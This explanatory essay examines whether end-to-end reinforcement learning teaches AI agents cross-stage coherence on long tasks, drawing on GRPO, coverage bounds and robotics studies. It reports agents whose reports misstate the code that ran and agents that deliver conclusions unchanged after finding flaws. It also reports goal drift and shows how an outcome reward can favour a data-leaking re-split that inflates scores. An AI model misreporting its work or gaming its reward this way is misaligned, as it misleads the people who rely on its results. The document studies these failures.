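# Whether end-to-end reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks trains cross-stage coherence

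## Whole-task training and the meaning of cross-stage coherence

End-to-end reinforcement learning trains AI agents on long tasks by having them attempt the whole task, from the first instruction to the finished product. Developers use a score on the result to update the underlying model. The main alternative is component training, in which developers split the task into parts, give each part its own starting point and check, and train the agent on the parts separately. Both methods suit agents that write software, search the web or run machine-learning experiments, where one task can take dozens or hundreds of steps.

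Because the parts of such a task depend on one another, an agent can do each part competently and still get the whole task wrong, for example by reading an outdated file near the end or by answering a slightly different question from the one it began with. Whole-task training lowers the score for these mistakes when the scorer can detect them. They rarely occur in component training, because each exercise starts from a correct state that a developer prepared. This is a reason to expect whole-task training to teach a kind of consistency that component training doesn't, but whether it does is an empirical question.

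### Agents, harnesses and rollouts

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model writes its next command. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that the commands go to tools such as a shell or a browser, and the tools act on an environment that keeps its state. For example, a file the agent wrote at step 5 is still there at step 50.

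The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, stores the files and builds the prompt the model reads at each step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can attend to at once. Long tasks often exceed it, and many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, and each rollout gets its own copy of the environment so that attempts cannot interfere with each other.

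### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example transcripts, often ones that a stronger model produced. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a score based only on the finished result.

Whether to train by imitation or by reward is a separate choice from whether to train on whole tasks or on parts of them. In *Skill2Env*, the AllSpark Team (2026) fine-tuned a model by imitation on 1,500 transcripts of complete tasks, and the model's average score over seven agent benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 45.0. So when a model improves after reinforcement learning on whole tasks, the gain may come from the whole tasks alone or from the reinforcement learning alone. Finding out which requires a comparison that changes only one of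 them at a time.

An early example of the combination comes from Apple. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps. In one task, the user owes two friends money for a trip, and the agent must find the amounts in text messages and pay them. The agent had up to 40 exchanges with the environment per attempt, and its reward was the share of tests that the final state passed. After training on 24 scenarios, it consulted the apps' documentation about 60% more often, and words such as "assuming" became about thirty times rarer in its reasoning. Neither change was rewarded directly, so the result shows that a reward based only on the final state can change how an agent behaves during the task. The experiment did not test whether separate drills would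 have had the same effect.

The most common training method for this purpose is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the checker scores each attempt. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely in future and those that score below it less likely (*COPO*, 2025). GRPO weights each attempt by its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure a weight of about −0.6.

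In its basic form, the method applies the same push to every token the model wrote in an attempt, whether the token belonged to a decisive choice at step 3 or to a pleasantry at step 90. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every push is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the general point that the signal vanishes when the attempts in a group are alike. PPO, an older method that some developers now prefer for long tasks, avoids the group comparison by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going.

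### A four-stage example

An agent might have to (1) split a dataset into training and test portions and save the test file, (2) train a model, (3) evaluate the model, and (4) write up the result. Each of these is a stage, a part of the task that produces something a later part needs. The agent sets the test portion aside because a fair evaluation needs data that played no part in training. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, gives 80:20 as a conventional split and notes that a random seed, a number that fixes the shuffle, often controls which rows go into each portion.

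Suppose the dataset has 10,000 rows. Stage 1 puts 8,000 in the training file and 2,000 in the test file. At stage 3 the agent writes a new evaluation script that calls the splitting function again with a different seed. The new test set also has 2,000 rows, but on average 1,600 of them are rows the model trained on, so the score now mostly measures performance on training data.

Every stage passes its own check. Stage 1 produced two files with no rows in common. Stage 2 produced a working model. The stage 3 script ran without error and correctly computed the accuracy on the rows it used as the test set. The figure in the stage 4 report matches the stage 3 log. But the conclusion is wrong, and only a check that compares the rows used at stage 3 with the file saved at stage 1 would catch the error.

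The fault in the example is data leakage, which human researchers commit regularly. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines, and notes that leakage often produces no visible error, only a suspiciously good score. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) ran clean and leaky versions of the same workflow on the same data and found that training on evaluation data raised the AUC (a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by between 0.001 and 0.073. An increase of 0.001 is harmless, but one of 0.073 could easily reverse a comparison between two methods.

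How often agents make this mistake is less clear. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested automated research systems for predefined kinds of leakage and found none in any run of one system, The AI Scientist v2. The example is useful for its structure, but the failure may not be typical.

### What the term covers

A run has cross-stage coherence when its later stages use the artifacts, decisions and goal from earlier stages, or revise them openly and update everything that depends on them. An artifact is anything a stage leaves for later use, such as a file, a script or a recorded result. A revision is open if the record shows which version is current. Coherence is one part of integration, the ability to carry a task through all its stages to a correct result.

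The definition has two parts, and a run can fail one without failing the other. Artifact consistency concerns the things a run produces. For example, the evaluation should use the saved test file, and the report should describe the code that actually ran. The AllSpark Team lists twenty varieties as recipes for building difficult tasks. In one, several valid revisions of a file exist and later steps must all use the designated one. Another requires the agent to keep to a convention it adopted early, and a third requires the final claims to agree with the results available at the end. The list was developed through task generation, so it describes possible failures but gives little information about how often they occur.

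In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and harness, using an AI judge to compare each run's report with its code, logs and data. In 72.1% of runs the judge found that the code differed from the method the agent claimed, and in 77.5% that a conclusion did not follow from the method. The evidence against the report was usually in the agent's own directory. The judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages still deserve some caution, because the study does not report agreement separately for each kind of failure.

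Goal consistency concerns the purpose of the work. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define its failure, goal drift, as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, later used the same simulated stock market. They instructed an agent to hold low-emission stocks for a first phase and then switch to maximizing profit. A weak model ran the first phase and failed to switch properly; stronger models, all from 2025, then took over its portfolio. Most of them identified the new goal correctly and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but kept the old environmental holdings, which the instructions explicitly covered too. With the longer first phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably sold them off within ten steps. Menon and colleagues class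 keeping the old holdings as a form of goal drift. It is at least as natural to call it a failure of artifact consistency, since the agent knew the current goal but did not bring an earlier product of the run into line with it.

Coherence is also different from skill within a stage, and *ChainSWE* (2026) separates the two by experiment. Its agents fix a chain of bugs in one codebase, and they attempt each later bug both in the code left by their own earlier edits and in a perfect copy. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the perfect copy and 36.5% in their own code. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix in the perfect copy. Lack of skill at the bug itself cannot explain those 318 failures, but not all of them are lapses of coherence. Where *ChainSWE* could trace a failure to a single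 shared file, the usual cause was something the agent had left undone earlier. A coherent agent can fail this way because building faithfully on its own incomplete work carries the earlier error forward.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, begins by distinguishing three terms that are often confused. Long context is a property of the model, meaning that it can attend to many tokens at once. Long-term memory is a property of the system, meaning that information from one step or session remains available at a later one. A long horizon is a property of the task, meaning that it requires many sequential steps. None of the three guarantees coherence. In the running example, the path of the saved test file may be in the context window while the agent writes the line that splits the data again. Conversely, an agent with a short context window can stay coherent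 by reading a note on disk.

Tests of stored memory support this. In *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), later subtasks depend on earlier ones without restating them. For instance, an agent that has bought a television must later pick a stand that fits it. Agents that score almost perfectly on older recall tests do poorly on these tasks. Recalling a fact on request is evidently easier than noticing, unprompted, that it constrains the current choice.

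### Hard cases

An agent that redoes all the earlier work at every stage never relies on its artifacts, and it is unclear whether to call it coherent. Redoing the work can help it recover from an early error. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) passed arithmetic word problems through four stages and planted a wrong answer at the first. The model Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when each later stage saw only its predecessor's output, and 69% when the later stages could also see the original problem. With the original problem visible, replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line made no detectable difference for that model, which suggests that the later stages were solving the problem afresh.

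That works because a word problem has one right answer, so anyone who redoes the work will reach it again. But the task statement doesn't determine which 2,000 rows a random split puts in the test set, so an agent without the file or the seed cannot rebuild the split. If the agent splits the data again at stage 3, retrains on the new training portion and says so in the report, its result is valid. The run is also coherent under the definition, because the agent replaced an artifact and used the replacement for the rest of the run. If it splits again but keeps the old model, the run fails in the way already described. A measure of coherence that only counts reused files would penalize both runs equally.

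In real research, there are often good reasons to change an earlier decision. Suppose the agent notices at stage 3 that the data contain several records per patient and that some patients appear in both files of the saved split. The split leaks, so keeping it would be a mistake. The coherent response is to split by patient, retrain, evaluate again and report the change. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) suggests handling such changes with a graph that links requirements to decisions, artifacts and evidence, so that a change to one shows what else needs revision.

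Agents tend to fail at cross-stage coherence by not acting on problems they have already found. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues audited, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during review but delivered its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely trained. The agent wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", yet opened the abstract with it. Retraining the network or adding a one-line baseline would have fixed the problem.

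Coherence is a relation among the stages of a run, so an agent can be fully coherent while working on the wrong problem. In another of the audited runs, the task called for a measure of prediction error, but the agent studied how far the adoption of digital tools differed between small firms of different sizes. It did this carefully, even correcting its own assumption about group sizes, and scored zero for agreement with the intended conclusion. The run was coherent because its stages fit together and the agent kept the goal it had settled on at the beginning. It failed at integration because its result was incorrect.

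The last case is consistency that the harness supplies. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that gives each stage a file with the hypothesis, task setup and metrics, or a summary of the experiments so far. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the harness clears the context window when the agent asks and opens the next episode with the agent's saved notes; the paper calls the resulting coherence "structural". *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes software that tracks where data came from and rejects leaky evaluations, which would stop the error in the running example at stage 3. Runs under such harnesses can be fully coherent, but that coherence belongs to the system and may disappear when the same model works without the support. If a harness forces every attempt to use the saved test file, the attempts also don't differ on that point, so GRPO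 has nothing to compare and the training cannot teach the model to make the choice itself.

Chen, Wang and Qu list dividing credit between model and harness among the field's open measurement problems. Fei and colleagues attribute the deficit to the models because the same failures recur in all eight model-harness combinations. Their design gives this conclusion only limited support, because no model was tested in more than one harness. Six of the combinations use Claude Code, and each of the other two uses its own harness.

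### Why final success is a poor measure

The success rate for whole tasks seems to offer a simple measure of coherence. If an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time, and the stages are independent, it should complete about 66% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A lower rate would seem to indicate a problem between the stages.

Comparing whole-task success with the product of the stage pass rates assumes that failures at different stages are independent. Suppose an agent attempts a set of four-stage tasks, failing every stage of the one task in ten that is very obscure and passing every stage of the rest. Each stage has a pass rate of 90%, and so does the whole task. If a second agent fails each stage on a different tenth of the tasks, its stage pass rates are also 90%, but its whole-task success is 60%. Neither agent has any problem connecting its stages, although one scores above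 the product, 66%, and the other below it. If the first agent did have such a problem, and it lowered whole-task success from 90% to 66%, the result would match the product and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

Peng and colleagues propose a more careful version of the comparison. The evaluator fixes the stages and starting states in advance and measures the same agent's success rate on each stage. Multiplying these rates within each task, then averaging over tasks, gives a predicted success rate before the evaluator looks at complete runs. They call the logarithm of predicted over actual success the horizon residual. For four repairs at 80% each, the prediction is 41%, so an agent that completes 10% has a residual of about 1.4. The cause of a mismatch can't be determined from the residual alone. A prepared starting state may reveal information that the agent would otherwise have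 to find, which inflates the prediction. An agent that catches its own errors midway can beat the prediction, which can hide a loss elsewhere.

An agent can also receive credit it doesn't deserve. In the audit by Fei and colleagues, one agent found the published design for its question, called it replicable, and then computed a different quantity without using the method it had praised. Its conclusion happened to be in the right direction, and it received full marks. To measure coherence itself, experimenters therefore have to examine output reuse, later-step success and joint success within the rollout.

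The undeserved success is the more serious problem for training, because the score also affects what the model does in later runs. Suppose the checker in the running example rewards the accuracy figure in the final report. The attempt that splits the data a second time will tend to report a higher figure than the attempts that use the saved file. Its score is then above the group average, so GRPO makes the second split more likely.

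## Why skill at each stage may not add up to the whole task

Component training lets developers check every stage strictly, so an agent can't earn credit for a high final score that it got by testing on the wrong rows. The argument that an agent can pass all of those checks and still fail the whole task has three premises:

1. In a full run, every stage after the first starts from the state that earlier stages left behind.
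2. Component training starts each stage from a state that a developer prepared, and prepared states differ from the ones that arise in full runs.
3. A low error rate on one set of states puts no limit on the error rate on a different set.

If all three hold, component training can leave the connections between stages untrained. In the running example, an exercise for the evaluation stage might give the agent a folder containing a trained model and a test file. In a full run, the folder also contains the original 10,000 rows and the script that split them. The exercise omits both, so the agent could pass it repeatedly without ever having the chance to split the data again.

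*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) observes that once a learner makes a mistake, it may face situations that never occurred in the expert's demonstrations, and so make further mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the standard bound. If each step is worth one point, a learner that errs with probability ε at each of H steps loses at most about εH² points relative to the expert. At a 1% error rate, the bound is about 1 of the 10 points on a ten-step task, but all 100 points on a hundred-step task. It grows with the square of H because a mistake can occur at any step and can spoil all the steps after it.

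Combining separately trained skills can also cause problems when no skill has made a mistake. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skill can finish correctly but leave the next to start from a state unlike those it was trained on.

### The coverage bound

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, turn the argument into an inequality. They call an exercise in a single skill an atomic task, and a task that requires several dependent steps a compound task. An atomic task might present a search tree (numbers stored in a branching order) and ask the model to delete the number 2. A compound task might ask for five insertions and deletions in a row, starting from an empty tree. The inequality is:

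Pr(failure on the compound task) ≤ C_T(q) × ε_atom

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the number of steps in the compound task.
- A decision context, c, is the skill that can come next together with its input. "Delete 2 from this tree" is the same context whether it is an exercise or step 4 of a longer task.
- q(c) is the share of the atomic training data that has context c.
- ε_atom is the model's average error rate on contexts drawn from q.
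- μ_t(c) is the probability that context c comes up at step t of a full run, given no mistakes so far.
- C_T(q), the coverage factor, is the largest value that (μ_1(c) + … + μ_T(c)) / q(c) takes for any context. It is large when full runs often meet a context that is rare in the atomic data.

The proof starts from the fact that a failed run must contain a first mistake. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the first mistake happens at that step. For step t, this chance is at most the model's error rate averaged over the contexts that come up at step t. Summing over the steps gives each context c a total weight of μ_1(c) + … + μ_T(c), which by definition is at most C_T(q) times the context's share of the atomic data.

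The coverage factor is at least T, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. Each step occurs in exactly one context, so the weights sum to T over all contexts, while the shares q(c) sum to 1. The ratio of weight to share must therefore be at least T for some context. It equals T for every context only when coverage is matched, meaning that each context appears in the atomic data in proportion to how often it occurs in full runs.

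Suppose a task has ten steps, the atomic error rate is 1% and coverage is matched. Then C_T(q) is 10, and the bound on failure is 10%. If the errors were independent, the failure rate would be 9.6%, so the bound is close to exact in this case.

Now suppose one context comes up once in every run but makes up only 1% of the atomic data, where matched coverage would give it 10%. Its ratio is 1/0.01, so C_T(q) is at least 100. With an error rate of 1%, the bound is then at least 100%, which any failure rate satisfies. If the model always got that context wrong and all the others right, its atomic error rate would be 1%, but it would fail every full run.

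He and colleagues prove that this can happen at any length. Their example is a task that inserts the numbers 1 to T into a list, one at a time. If the exercises cover all the insertions equally and a model gets only the last one wrong, its atomic error rate is 1/T and it never completes the task. With 100 insertions, the model is 99% accurate on the exercises but fails the task every time. So no guarantee based on atomic error alone can hold for tasks of every length.

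The bound also depends on three assumptions, one of which is that every context that can arise in a correct run appears somewhere in the atomic data. This assumption fails for some branching tasks, where two different skills are available at once and the model has to choose between them. An exercise in a single skill never includes that choice, so even perfect atomic accuracy does not limit the failure rate on these tasks.

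Another assumption is that the model's output depends on the history only through the current state, which includes the task and all the intermediate results so far. The last assumption, context invariance, is that the model is equally likely to err on a given context wherever that context appears. He and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption makes the guarantee optimistic, because it leaves out errors caused by embedding a step in a longer task. The second split in the running example is an error of this kind. "Evaluate this model on this test file" is the same context in the exercise and in the full run, but the agent has other data to use only in the full run.

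Experiments with language models show that context invariance can fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model read one word and added its number to a running total. Every turn required the same skill, and Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first. Yet within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the experimenters put more wrong answers into the history, even though they scored each update relative to the previous total.

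### From whole tasks back to parts

He and his colleagues also derive a bound in the opposite direction. Suppose each compound task has only one possible first step, and a mistake there can't be repaired. Every first-step mistake then causes the whole task to fail, so the first-step error rate can't exceed the failure rate on whole tasks. A model that fails 5% of whole tasks gets the first step wrong at most 5% of the time, however many steps follow.

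To apply this to a separate set of exercises, He and colleagues multiply the failure rate by another coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio of a context's share of the exercises to its share of first steps. If a context makes up 20% of the exercises but 10% of first steps, the factor is at least 2, and the bound rises from 5% to at least 10%.

The theorem covers only contexts that can come first. This restriction matters little for data structures, where any insertion could be the first step. In the running example, a high success rate on whole tasks would limit the agent's errors in splitting the data, but the theorem gives no such limit for evaluation or writing. The same reasoning would extend to later steps if mistakes there were also fatal, but He and colleagues prove it only for the first step.

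The condition about repair also matters, because an agent that often splits a task badly at first but then notices and corrects the mistake could complete most of its tasks while doing poorly on a one-shot splitting exercise.

A longer task therefore weakens the guarantee that a model with low error at each stage will have low error on the whole task, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee in the other direction. Both guarantees concern the error rates of an already trained model. They don't settle which kind of training gives lower error rates, an empirical question that the training experiments in the same paper address.

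### Stage transitions in robotics

Roboticists have met this problem repeatedly because they often chain separately trained skills into long behaviors. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes it as the "hand-off" problem, in which one skill ends in a state that the next was never trained on or cannot succeed from. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that the same subtasks succeed less often in sequence than when each is started independently.

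In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested why a robot policy's skills fail when run in sequence. The policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They ran 64 ordered pairs of its skills ten times each in simulation. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time alone, but only 14.2% of the time when one ran directly after another. Returning the arm to its starting pose between skills raised success to 82.8%, and also putting displaced objects back raised it to 92.8%.

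Most of the loss thus came from the position of the arm, which is easy to reset. But objects moved in an earlier stage can also cause failure. After opening a drawer, the robot failed all ten attempts to push a plate, even with its arm reset, because the arm hit the open drawer. Hiding the drawer from the camera changed nothing, but closing it led to ten successes out of ten. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "done is not ready", since the robot had opened the drawer correctly but left it in the way of the next stage.

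Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, studied chains of three skills in a simulator that already resets the robot arm between skills. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when run alone, so about 49% of chains should succeed if errors are independent. Instead, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. These figures come from ten chains that the experimenters selected for their low success rates, but over the whole benchmark the relative loss was still 45% across one transition and 51% across two. When the experimenters restored the scene exactly, success on the ten chains rose to 51.8%, close to the rate expected with independent errors.

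Skills that work separately may still fail to add up to a whole task, even when a controlling agent checks each one. Rui and colleagues had an agent direct a simulated household robot, verify each skill from camera images, and retry or replan when a check failed. From prepared starting states, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials (87%). In full runs, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. If each step independently had an 87% chance of success, a robot that stopped at its first failure would complete, on average, about 44% of a typical twelve-step plan. The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples are small and the skill trials and full runs used different judges.

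*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei et al., 2026) tested five policies on physical robots. Each policy learned from demonstrations of 15 atomic tasks per robot, then attempted 12 new tasks that combined them. On the single-arm robot, the best policy, Pi0.5, scored an average of 83.3% on the atomic tasks but completed only 15.8% of its attempts at the combined tasks.

These two numbers overstate the gap because the first includes partial credit and the second counts only complete successes. With partial credit, the score on the combined tasks was 30.4%. Counting only complete successes, Pi0.5 averaged 46.2% on physical skills and 94.3% on language constraints such as color or position. If errors were independent, Pi0.5 would complete a task that needs one physical skill and two constraints about 41% of the time. This estimate is rough because the physical skills vary greatly in difficulty, but a substantial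 gap remains under either measure.

ATOM-Bench is weaker evidence about transitions between stages, because ten of the twelve combined tasks for the single-arm robot involve only one kind of physical skill, with extra conditions in the instruction. For example, the robot has to push the triangular block that is to the left of the cylinder. Most of the failures are therefore failures to combine several requirements within one action.

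All four of these experiments used skills learned by imitation. The results show that separately learned skills can fail badly when combined, but they don't show that reinforcement learning on whole tasks would prevent those failures.

### Objections to the premises

The coverage bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, so the actual rate can be low even when the bound is high. If a model's error rate is 1% in every context it meets, it will fail at most 10% of ten-step tasks, even if the exercises covered those contexts badly and the bound is above 100%. Models often handle situations their training didn't include. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the open drawer ruined five of the nine skills that could follow it but barely affected three others, whose movements didn't pass through the space the drawer occupied. Poor coverage makes failure at a join possible, but a test is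 needed to find out whether it happens.

The bound also treats every mistake as if it might be fatal. An agent that detects and repairs four out of five mistakes would cut a 10% failure rate to 2%. The robot experiments suggest that repair works when the agent can do something other than repeat the failed skill. In the study by Wagh and colleagues, allowing eight attempts at a skill raised success from 35% to 100% when the robot started from clean states, but eight attempts from bad starting states produced no successes. Zhang and colleagues found that instructing the policy to close the drawer worked once in 280 attempts, while a program of about 30 lines closed it 98.6% of the time. With such repairs, success on pairs of skills reached 92.3%, almost the same as with a perfect reset.

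Software agents can write programs and inspect files, so they have more ways to repair a mistake than a robot with a fixed set of skills. But the agents that Fei and colleagues audited often found serious flaws and left their conclusions unchanged. Component training also gives little practice at repairing mistakes when every exercise starts from a correct state.

More general training can still provide some resistance to earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues repeated their running-total test with Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, although the experimenters had not trained the models on this task. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern in the history, or that removing earlier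 reasoning from the history may have reduced its influence. But ignoring old errors is easier when each update is scored separately than when later work depends on a faulty file. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) accepts the finding about reasoning models but also cites evidence that models do not recover after going wrong in a conversation.

The premise about prepared states is the easiest to attack, because developers can start component training from realistic mid-task states. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for, grasp and lift a cube. Training for each skill after the first started from states in which the previous skill had succeeded. When the skills ran in sequence, each one's success rate was within 3 percentage points of its rate alone.

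The chain of separately trained stages succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for a single policy that learned the whole task by reinforcement learning. One of the single policy's fifteen training runs failed completely, and the others averaged about 98%. The experiment doesn't settle which method is better, because the chain needed only about two-thirds as many training steps, and the methods also differed in their rewards and in how much of the movement was scripted. It does show that training stages separately can still include training the transitions between them.

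Realistic starting states are of limited use if the earlier stage ends in a state that makes the later one very difficult. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (An, De Vincenti and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to deliver boxes. A method with a separate controller for each stage succeeded 52.8% of the time. Its first controller learned to stand close to the box, ready to grasp it, and the robot had trouble learning to lift from that position.

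A method that trains each new controller to perform all the preceding stages too reached 91.2%. An and colleagues' own method, which uses one controller for all stages, reached 93.6%. That controller received rewards for each stage, so the comparison does not test training on the final result alone. Another single controller, with a different reward scheme, never completed the task. The separate controllers' failure still shows a problem that better starting states can't fix. The lifting controller cannot change where the first controller leaves the robot, however long it trains.

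## How a reward at the end can shape an early decision

End-to-end reinforcement learning uses the score for the finished result to train every action in the attempt, including the first. Training can therefore favor an early choice that helps only at a much later stage.

### The policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change a model's parameters so that its expected reward rises fastest. *GraphHCA* (2026) gives it for agent tasks as:

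∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t × ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and J(θ) is the average final reward of a model with those parameters.
- s_t is the situation at step t, and a_t is the action the model takes there.
- π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation.
- ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the logarithm of this probability.
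- A_t, the advantage, is the expected final reward after the action minus the expected final reward just before the choice.
- Σ_t adds up the steps of an attempt, and E averages over attempts.

Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative advantage become less likely. But the final score shows only whether the attempt succeeded, and the advantage of each step has to be estimated. GRPO uses the attempt's weight as the estimate for every step. For attempt i, the weight is:

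A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here R_i is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts at the task, and std is the standard deviation of their scores.

### A choice that pays off two stages later

Suppose the agent in the running example saves the test file half the time and otherwise keeps the split only in memory. An exercise for stage 1 might check only that the two portions have the right sizes and share no rows. Both choices then earn the same score, so each has an advantage of zero and training doesn't make the agent more likely to save the file.

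On the full task, the agent needs the same rows again at stage 3. Suppose saving the file raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. The average before the choice is 40%, so saving has an advantage of +0.2 and not saving has one of −0.2. If a single parameter z sets the probability of saving at 1/(1 + e^−z), then ∇ log π is +0.5 for saving and −0.5 for not saving. The gradient is:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.1

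The first 0.5 in each term is how often the agent makes that choice. A step of size 1 in this direction raises the probability of saving from 50% to about 52.5%, and additional steps raise it further.

Whole-task training can teach an agent to save a file in stage 1 that it will need in stage 3, even if the checker never looks for that file. If a developer knew about this dependency, they could require the file in the stage 1 exercise, and component training would then teach the same habit, probably with less noise. So whole-task training has the greatest advantage when developers don't foresee the dependency.

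The gap between 20% and 60% also depends on the agent sometimes looking for the file at stage 3. If it never does, saving the file makes no difference and gets no credit. Saving and looking have to develop together, since each is useful only if the agent already sometimes does the other.

Chen and colleagues observed an agent learning this kind of preparation in AppWorld. One task was to remind the user's roommates about unpaid payment requests. The untrained agent guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people. The trained agent looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. The reward didn't directly score how the agent identified the roommates.

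### How weak later stages hide the signal

An early choice can receive credit only if the agent sometimes completes the rest of the task. Suppose the agent is so bad at the later stages that its success rates are ten times lower, 6% with the saved file and 2% without it. Saving the file still triples the success rate, but the effect is much harder to detect.

The signal is the difference between the two success rates. The noise is the standard deviation of the score over all attempts, which is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall success rate.

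| | Strong later stages | Weak later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Success with and without the saved file | 60% and 20% | 6% and 2% |
| Signal | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Attempts needed for a difference of two standard errors | 24 | 384 |
| Groups of eight in which all scores are equal | 2% | 72% |

The signal falls by a factor of 10 and the noise by only 2.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 4. This requires 16 times as many attempts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the ratio. In a large group, the ratio is also the difference in average GRPO weight between attempts that save the file and attempts that don't.

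Most of the loss occurs because failures stop being informative when the later stages are weak. Three-quarters of the successful attempts saved the file, whether the later stages were strong or weak. Among the failures, one-third saved it when the later stages were strong, and 49% did when they were weak. With weak later stages, training therefore has to rely almost entirely on rare successes.

The last row of the table follows from a formula in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts have the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, in which case the group produces no gradient. When p is 4%, a group of eight that contains a success usually contains only one. GRPO gives that attempt a weight of about +2.6, although there is a one-in-four chance that it didn't save the file. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial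 Self-Play* (2026) formally makes the same point that updates are noisy when very few samples contribute successes.

Such groups can also shrink the contribution of other attempts, because the update averages over the whole batch. In the agent training that *Selective Rollout* (2026) examined, about 40% of the attempts in a batch had zero advantage. Raising the success rate of the later stages first would reduce both problems, which is one reason to begin with shorter tasks.

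### One score for hundreds of actions

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that agents' attempts run from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a success also rewards steps that contributed nothing. For example, *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In one successful attempt, it washed the pot, which did nothing to cool it. Search agents often keep searching after they have enough evidence, a habit that *BranPO* (2026) tries to reduce by removing the credit for the extra searches.

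With enough attempts, these errors cancel out. If a step makes no difference, attempts that include it succeed as often, on average, as attempts that reach the same point and do something else. A group of eight is too small for the errors to cancel. Suppose each attempt contains 100 irrelevant yes-or-no choices, all made at random, and two of the eight attempts succeed. The two successes will agree on about 50 of those choices, and the update will push the model toward nearly all of the 50.

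Outcome rewards also do not penalize wasted effort, since attempts with the same final result receive the same reward however many failures they contain (*The Cost of Failure*, 2026). In one group that *Back to the Definition* (2026) examined, every attempt succeeded, though some included mistakes that had to be corrected. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal because all its attempts receive the same reward.

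### Estimating the value of a step

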